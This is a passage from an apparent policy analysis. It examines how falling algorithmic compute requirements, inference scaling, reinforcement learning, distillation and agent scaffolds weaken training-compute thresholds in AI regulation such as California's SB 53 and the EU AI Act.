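Other small experiments also give low rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made it only about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57× a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports a similar rate of about 1.6× a year, though with both the data and model size held fixed.

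These rates seem to conflict with the rapid fall in compute that Scher and Mertens and colleagues found among small models, probably in part because the experiments left out distillation and reasoning training, which can help small developers a great deal. Some improvements may even favour small training runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to doubt that new architectures will quickly make frontier capabilities achievable with little compute, but it gives much less assurance about small developers who can train their models on a larger model's outputs.

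In the most extreme form of scale dependence, the compute needed for a given capability would never fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. If a dangerous capability needed 10^26 FLOP in such a world, no later invention would let someone with 10^24 FLOP achieve it. The compute needed to reach fixed benchmark scores has fallen, so this isn't true in general, but it could still be roughly true of some capabilities.

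### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years, by the same formula that gives the lifetime of a cap's safety margin. In the table's example, a developer first reaches a dangerous capability on 1 January 2027 with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. The table shows when the same capability would need less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and less than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement.

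| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | Below 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Patel and Han, for small pre-training runs | 4.9 years (November 2031) | 9.8 years (October 2036) |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, for models up to 2023 | 2.1 years (February 2029) | 4.2 years (March 2031) |
| 10× | Ho, best guess in 2026 | 1 year (January 2028) | 2 years (January 2029) |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 0.56 years (July 2027) | 1.1 years (February 2028) |

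If the compute needed for the capability falls 10× a year, a developer could reproduce it one year after it first appeared without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk. After another year, a developer could reproduce it within MIRI's much stricter limit.

The calculation can err in both directions. The first developer to reach a capability may have used far more compute than necessary, as xAI apparently did with Grok 3, so a threshold based on the first model would be too high from the beginning. But if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the compute needed could take longer to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP than from 10^26 to 10^25, because each new method would help less in a smaller run.

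Some of the fastest measured progress may also come from the compute used to train the teachers of distilled models, which the European Commission does not count when applying the law. Counting it would make the compute a capability needs appear to fall more slowly, but a regulator could hardly enforce such a rule when the teacher belongs to another company.

A regulator can schedule revisions by deciding how far out of date a threshold may become. To keep the error below a factor of ten, it must revise the threshold about every 25 months if g is 3, every 12 months if g is 10, and every 7 months if g is 60. To keep the error below a factor of three, it must revise the threshold about every 12, 6 and 3 months, respectively.

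At 3× a year, the yearly reviews in SB 53 and Anthropic's framework could work well. The regulator could set the threshold at a third of the compute that a known dangerous capability needs, and that margin would last until the next review. At 10×, the margin would have to be tenfold, or a hundredfold if California's legislature took another year to act after the review. In the 14 months or so since Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen almost fourfold at the lowest of these three rates, about 15-fold at the middle one and about 130-fold at the highest.

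If the compute a capability needs fell 60× a year, revising the threshold yearly would hardly be practical. To last until the next review, a threshold for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would have to start at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. It would cover many harmless models from the first day, and a year later it would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator would need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models below the threshold.

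At slower rates, the regulator could use a simpler approach that doesn't require predicting g. At each review, it would look for the smallest training run known to have produced the capability of concern and set the new threshold safely below it. This would automatically correct for past progress, including any effect of scale. The regulator would still need a margin for progress before the next review and for undisclosed efficient models.

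## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from replacing training compute with inference compute. How much this weakens a training-compute threshold depends partly on how much extra inference makes up for a training run ten times smaller. It also depends on how much training compute a user can replace before more inference stops helping.

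### Longer reasoning and more attempts

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning "sequential inference" and repeated attempts "parallel inference". Parallel inference requires a way to select one answer, such as taking a majority vote or testing each one.

Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns because the easier tasks are solved first. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of tasks, which a model solves in 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of attempts. Ten attempts per task solve most of the first group, but the second group takes a hundred, the third a thousand and the fourth ten thousand. Each group adds the same amount to the score but takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. The user also has to identify the right answer, and a thousand attempts at a task in the third group produce about one right answer and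 999 wrong ones.

Longer reasoning can solve problems that no short attempt could, because the model builds on its earlier steps. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for a long time has to replace its earlier work with summaries, which may omit something important. Each new token also takes more compute as the text grows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens. If each doubling adds 3 percentage points, a gain of 30 points takes about a thousand times as many tokens.

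### Ord's argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that using more inference compute to run a deployed model could undermine training-compute thresholds. He cited estimates that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. That would use up the whole thousandfold margin in the earlier example of a 10^24 FLOP cap, without new training or better algorithms.

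Such a large increase is practical if it applies to only a few tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand times as much is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 chip about 47 minutes at half its peak speed. Answering a million questions a day this way would take about 33,000 of these chips.

Ord expects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to become somewhat less important overall. If good performance takes a lot of inference, most users gain less from free parameters because they still have to pay for the chips. A thief who wants to run a stolen model at scale has the same problem. But someone who wants only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, would have more models to choose from, because extra inference would make some previously weak models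 good enough.

Access would also become less equal. By 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. If a capability takes a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can complete only a hundredth as many tasks, so the capability would spread more slowly at first.

High prices may not restrict access for long. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Part of this fall comes from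 newer models, but cheaper chips and better inference software also make existing open models cheaper to run. High prices therefore delay poorer attackers more than they stop them, and a government or a large criminal group could pay immediately.

Ord wants to keep compute thresholds. He expects models with more training compute to remain the most capable because they also benefit from inference compute. He also notes that current techniques for scaling inference often plateau. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he added that he expected gains from inference scaling to start running out soon.

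He suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Most leading models now have such post-training, so the rule would work much like a single threshold at the lower figure. He also suggests giving models large inference budgets during testing. EU law would allow models to be classified on the basis of such tests, but SB 53 would not.

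### The exchange rate

Ord's estimates came partly from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results for several techniques. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that each technique could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude while raising inference compute by somewhat more than one. Ruiloba Portilla gives their range as one to two orders of magnitude. They had no figure for step-by-step reasoning, and most models of the time used little inference compute. Current reasoning models use much more by default, so they already replace some training compute with inference compute.

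In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in newer models while he was a fellow at MIRI, whose proposed thresholds he was examining. He matched public benchmark results with estimates of the models' training compute, grouped the models by that compute, and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Scores levelled off as token use rose, and the groups with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

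Ruiloba Portilla's example uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens in total, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times as many, and rounding cannot explain the discrepancy. By his token counts, inference substitutes for training somewhat better than he reports, though still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

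Even the corrected figure is rough. Each group spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the true gap between the two could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 times, depending on where the models fall within them. Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute could therefore take anywhere from 6 to 200 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also compared different models rather than one model with different token budgets. The models that used 1.6 million tokens probably had more reasoning training, which may explain some of their performance.

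Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute. If both developers used the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, the one with a tenth of the training compute would have a model about a third as large. Each token would take about a third as much compute, so 14.4 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times as much.

The table shows how much extra inference a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need to match larger models, if each exchange rate held over the whole range.

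| Extra inference to replace a factor of ten in training | To match 10^25 FLOP | To match 10^26 FLOP | To match 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 14× | 210× | 3,000× |
| Ord's example | 22× | 460× | 10,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100× | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

Ord's exchange rate is ordinary, but his example assumes that the exchange continues for three orders of magnitude of training compute. This is doubtful, as the GPQA Diamond comparison covers only one. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade-off usually works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

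A cleaner comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

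He found that extra inference tended to help the larger model more on harder benchmarks, which widened its lead there. But he had only two scores for each model on each benchmark, one at low reasoning effort and one at high. That is too few to show where the gains level off, and one unusual score could change the ratio considerably.

A smaller model can still outperform a larger one if it uses more reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the same two models on judging whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct. With more reasoning, the smaller model's score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, and the larger model's rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Combining many quick judgements from the smaller model barely helped. A training compute threshold between these two models would correctly identify the one with more potential, but people could still get better results from the exempt model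 by using more reasoning than users of the regulated one.

### Long tasks and teams of agents

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores for models from every period he examined levelled off as the models used more tokens, though on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before this happened. His data comes mainly from single runs on science and mathematics questions and includes little about agents that work on one task for hours.

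McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested agents at AISI with 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could summarise their earlier work and submit many answers. The gains beyond the budgets that testers typically use varied greatly:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
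| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The cybersecurity results are more worrying. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. In a related analysis, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of such tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, which found that raising the token limit from 2 million to 10 million let GPT-5.3 Codex handle hacking tasks that take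 a human 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours.

Newer models also made better use of large inference budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably, though the drop in tokens per solution was less consistent. They did not compare the models by training compute, so their results don't show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. But the results do show that a plateau measured on today's models is not a safe upper limit for later ones, which may use inference compute better even if their training runs are no larger.

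Independent attempts are a useful baseline for comparison on very long tasks. Suppose one group of agents makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first group produces the best one and wins with probability n/(n + m). With ten times as many attempts, it wins 91 per cent of the time. That is a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, and every further factor of ten adds another 400.

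*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with this standard on 14 open-ended problems, such as making chip software faster. Each agent could use up to 100 million tokens. Several initially improved faster than fresh attempts would, because they built on their own work. Later all four fell below the standard, although their solutions kept improving. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat a single long one by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. An attacker with a large budget would therefore do best to restart the agent occasionally, but would still get only a fixed gain from each tenfold increase in budget.

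Unlike the agents, whose progress slowed, the strongest human programmers improved faster as they learned about the problem, and they eventually overtook the agents in contests lasting several days. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that current agents do not keep learning during a task. If future agents did, inference compute could replace much more training compute than it can now.

Other agents gain even less from longer runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models with longer runs on four kinds of task. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and some agents got worse from the start.

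A team can split work among more agents, but those agents have to coordinate. If a lead agent must read a report from every member, the reports eventually fill its context window, and adding members only dilutes the useful information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this limit mathematically and cites experiments in which using a team helped little or hurt performance once a single agent was already strong. However, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of at most nine agents. Results from such small teams are weak evidence of how dozens or hundreds of agents would perform, especially on a job whose parts a computer can check separately, such as a long formal proof.

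### Answers that a computer can check

Ord's example is most plausible when answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that repeated attempts could then replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute, but would require six more orders of magnitude of inference compute. When answers were hard to check, repeated attempts could replace only one order of magnitude of training compute and would require about one and a half more of inference. Easy checking therefore lets inference replace much more training compute, but doesn't reduce the inference needed to replace each order of magnitude. With easy checking, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 by making a million times as many attempts, rather than Ord's 10,000.

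A few chips can run a million attempts. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a million attempts of 1,000 tokens each take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep could do this in about five hours at half their peak speed, or in about 20 days if each attempt took 100,000 tokens.

Checking answers also helps a model decide whether to continue. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by only 9 when it wasn't. Splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 per cent. A user without an answer key would gain less, because they would have to pick out the correct attempt. Splitting the budget helped much less on FrontierMath, where three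 of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains theoretically why a better base model matters more when answers are hard to check. The user then relies on the model both to produce good candidate answers and to judge them accurately, and a larger model may do both better. Even with a perfect check, more attempts don't help a small model that never produces the right answer.

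Because of this distinction, training compute should be a better guide to what a general-purpose model can contribute to biological weapons than to what it can contribute to hacking. A hacker can run an attack on a copy of the target and see at once whether it works. Someone designing a biological weapon may need a laboratory to test each proposal, so a million attempts would be far less useful.

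A regulator could account for inference compute by lowering the training-compute threshold. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold margin for ordinary tasks would put the threshold at 10^25. For hacking, the thousandfold saving that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible would put it at 10^23, less than a fifth of the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. A threshold that low would cover many harmless models. It would be more practical to test fewer models for hacking, with tens of millions of tokens per task, and the regulator could include the strongest open models below the threshold.

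## How much post-training, distillation and scaffolds add

Besides running a model for longer, a developer can train it further, teach it with a stronger model's outputs or connect it to tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods by their compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a new method improves the score of a model trained with compute C. If a model of the same family would need training compute C′ to match that score without the method, the gain is C′/C.

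Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Pre-training took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning added only about 10^19. Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests was at least 20. It hardly improved on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so its gain there was about 1.

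Davidson and colleagues took results from published papers and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5. The table shows six of them.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
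| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80× |

Many of these figures are minimums, because even the larger model used for comparison scored lower. But they come from the papers that introduced each method, which tend to feature the tasks it helps most. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with newer models, they found smaller gains. A gain of 20 in arithmetic is also worth much less than a training run 20 times larger, because the larger run would improve the model at nearly everything.

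The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Goemans and colleagues observe that basic tools and prompting methods are used everywhere, so current models already include much of the benefit.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The most important newer method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical version. In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and a program checks the final answers.

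The training program then compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The updated model then writes the next set of attempts.

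If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, each scores the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training. The researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they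 were compared with.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning when the model runs. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is about 3.2×.

These estimates are highly uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the calculation does not account for other improvements made at the same time. The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models had little advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

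### The share of training compute

Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and learning from it takes another 6N, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N per token for reinforcement learning. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pre-training (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) after about 11 trillion generated tokens, or 1.1 billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) also counts the compute used to run any model that scores the attempts.

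Few developers publish the share of compute that goes to post-training. Olmo 3, a family of open models, is an exception. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used at each stage of its development. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million chip-hours. Turning it into a reasoning model took another 97,000, or about 8 per cent of the total, while the version that simply follows instructions needed only 7,000.

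Some companies have gone much further. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. He adds that the roughly 10^26 FLOP of post-training does not seem to have improved the model much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at that scale. Epoch AI replies that the evidence is limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

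Post-training can use more compute than the original training run. The software company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the finished model's training compute came from the Kimi base. The rest came from Cursor's own training, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as further pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent for Composer 2.5.

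Cursor therefore used about three times the base model's compute to make Composer 2, and nearly six times to make Composer 2.5. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and both figures are far above that. If the base model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training would have raised the total from well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 2.7 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5.

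Even for a well-documented model, outsiders disagree about how much compute post-training used. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to turn its V3 base model into R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Khatri and colleagues estimated that this stage used 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of pre-training compute, while Epoch AI had earlier estimated a fifth.

Estimates from hardware records are especially unreliable for reinforcement learning, because chips spend most of this stage generating text, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent during pre-training. A regulator who assumed 50 per cent, as in the Commission's worked example, would overstate the number of operations by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

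### How far the gains can be predicted

Pre-training has had scaling laws since 2020, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of their experiments, B was about 2 for their best method. With that value, the model has made 10 per cent of its gain at a third of M, 90 per cent at three times M, and 99 per cent at ten times M. So 80 per cent of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute, and further training adds little unless the developer changes the model,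 the data or the method.

In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half. However, the prediction covered only a doubling of compute, and they measured performance on 1,000 maths problems held out from the training set, which were new to the model but similar to those it trained on.

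The ceiling also varied with the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives, so a forecaster cannot predict the result from a developer's planned compute alone.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar predictions on other kinds of task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, with some programming problems in one version, and extended each run to nearly twice the compute used to fit the predictions. The predictions held up well for maths but were less reliable for programming and planning. One run kept improving steadily while the other began to level off, and the early results had fitted both patterns almost equally well. Maths training also affected other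 skills unpredictably. On many tasks outside maths, the same training data improved either the Qwen model or a Gemma model and made the other worse.

The quality of the base model still helps predict performance after post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent in one small model. A maths model with a billion parameters also did better after reinforcement learning when it had been pre-trained for longer, though it is far smaller than frontier models.

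Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of both. On several maths benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle the base model rarely solved, that share rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

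When reinforcement learning only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, a user could have found them by running the base model repeatedly. The gains from reinforcement learning and from extra inference therefore overlap, and multiplying them would overestimate how far a model below a compute threshold could improve.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

A student model can learn from a teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. DistilBERT, an early example of the second method, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training DistilBERT took 3 per cent as much compute as training BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, counting only the student's training would include just 3 of the 103 units used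 to develop both models.

Developers now use distillation at a much larger scale. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models partly by distilling a larger one, Behemoth. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate training text for phi-4, and this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Morrison and colleagues estimated that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs combined.

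A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't always gain the teacher's broader abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained two students, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, on 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. The Qwen student improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse at many other tasks. The Gemma student got worse on every test outside maths.

Legal definitions differ in how much of this compute they count. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model, 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data for a student model, and 9 × 10^24 to train the student. Under the Commission's method, the student's total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. California's definition probably counts only the 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of its threshold. Neither includes the teacher's training, which would bring the total to 2.1 × 10^26,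 about 23 times the compute used to train the student.

New York's original text would have covered this student because it included distilled models whose own compute cost more than $5 million. The student's compute would cost $6.3 million at Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP.

### The data-generation loop

Extra inference can also improve the next model. Ord describes a loop in which a developer lets a model reason for longer or make many attempts, then trains a new model of similar size to give the improved answers without the extra work. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. If each round succeeds, capability keeps rising even though the models don't get larger.

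DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. At each stage, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through thousands of continuations to choose better moves than the neural network could find alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network played at a professional level even without the search.

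Go has clear rules and an undisputed winner, which most uses of language models lack. Ord warns that the improvement might stop after a few rounds, require larger models each time or take too long. It might also work only in fields such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Both steps of the loop are possible with language models, since extra inference improves their answers and student models can learn from better answers. DeepSeek has completed at least one round. According to Epoch AI, it built an early version of R1 on its V2.5 model and used the result to help train V3, which became the base for the released R1. Because V3 was also a new base model, nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from the loop.

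Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a related method that the company uses within a single training run. When the model chooses the wrong tool, for example, Cursor adds a hint that makes a valid alternative more likely, then trains the model to make that choice without the hint. Cursor also gave the model harder problems as it improved. But the hint supplies information the model lacked, so this is not clear evidence that a model can keep improving through extra inference alone.

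Evidence that a laboratory has run the full loop many times is much weaker. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one more round. In October 2025 he wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to use the method successfully for language models. DeepSeek and Cursor have used parts of the loop, but neither example shows repeated gains like AlphaGo Zero's.

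If the loop works, a model's official compute total could depend on whether the developer keeps training the same model or starts a new one each round. Suppose the first model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and each round takes another 10^24 to generate data and 10^24 to continue training that model. After four rounds, the total under the EU's method is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch each round, every model takes 4 × 10^24 for training and 10^24 for data. Each model's total stays at 5 × 10^24 however many rounds came before, because the compute used to train the earlier models, which serve only as teachers, is not counted. The second developer uses more compute overall but has a lower official total.

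### Measured gains from scaffolds

The LATS scaffold in the table lets a model write several versions of a program, test them, reflect on its mistakes and pursue the most promising version. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompts on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

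LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute. In Ord's example, increasing inference compute about 22-fold has the same effect as increasing training compute tenfold. At that rate, an 80-fold increase in inference compute would match a 26-fold increase in training compute, even without a scaffold. The scaffold's main contribution may have been a practical way to use the extra inference compute.

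Goemans and colleagues cite a newer result in which recursive self-aggregation let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Here too, nobody can calculate the gain precisely, because the method relied on extra inference and OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute.

Tools can give a model facts it never learned, which longer reasoning cannot do. In the WebGPT project, OpenAI taught versions of GPT-3 to search the web and choose the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, this improved a 760-million-parameter model more than replacing it with the full GPT-3, which took 220 times as much compute to train.

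For some tasks, a compute-equivalent gain is meaningless. Researchers have connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that it could plan and carry out chemical experiments. A language model without that equipment cannot run an experiment, so no amount of extra training compute would produce the same result.

### What a running total of training compute captures

If regulators count all training compute from the first pre-training run onwards, the total includes reinforcement learning. Ord notes that inference during training counts towards the EU's threshold, so the total covers the compute used to generate the model's practice attempts as well as the compute used to update it. It also includes further training by companies such as Cursor, provided the law adds the base model's compute to theirs.

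But a training stage can use little compute and still have a large effect. If a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, reasoning training on the scale of o1's would raise the total to at most 9.6 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold. On some tasks, the model might then perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could count each reinforcement learning operation more heavily, but the right weight would fall as the model approached its performance ceiling, which differs between methods.

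Legislators could also add the teacher's compute to the student's total. A rule that counted all of it would cover every small model distilled from a frontier model, including many harmless ones. New York's original text avoided this by covering only students that cost at least a set amount to train, but such a rule covers fewer models as training gets cheaper.

Training compute totals don't reflect what tools and scaffolds add, because these need little or no training. Toolformer's fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to its training compute, and LATS added none. If someone connects a model that can only answer questions to a laboratory, its official total stays the same.

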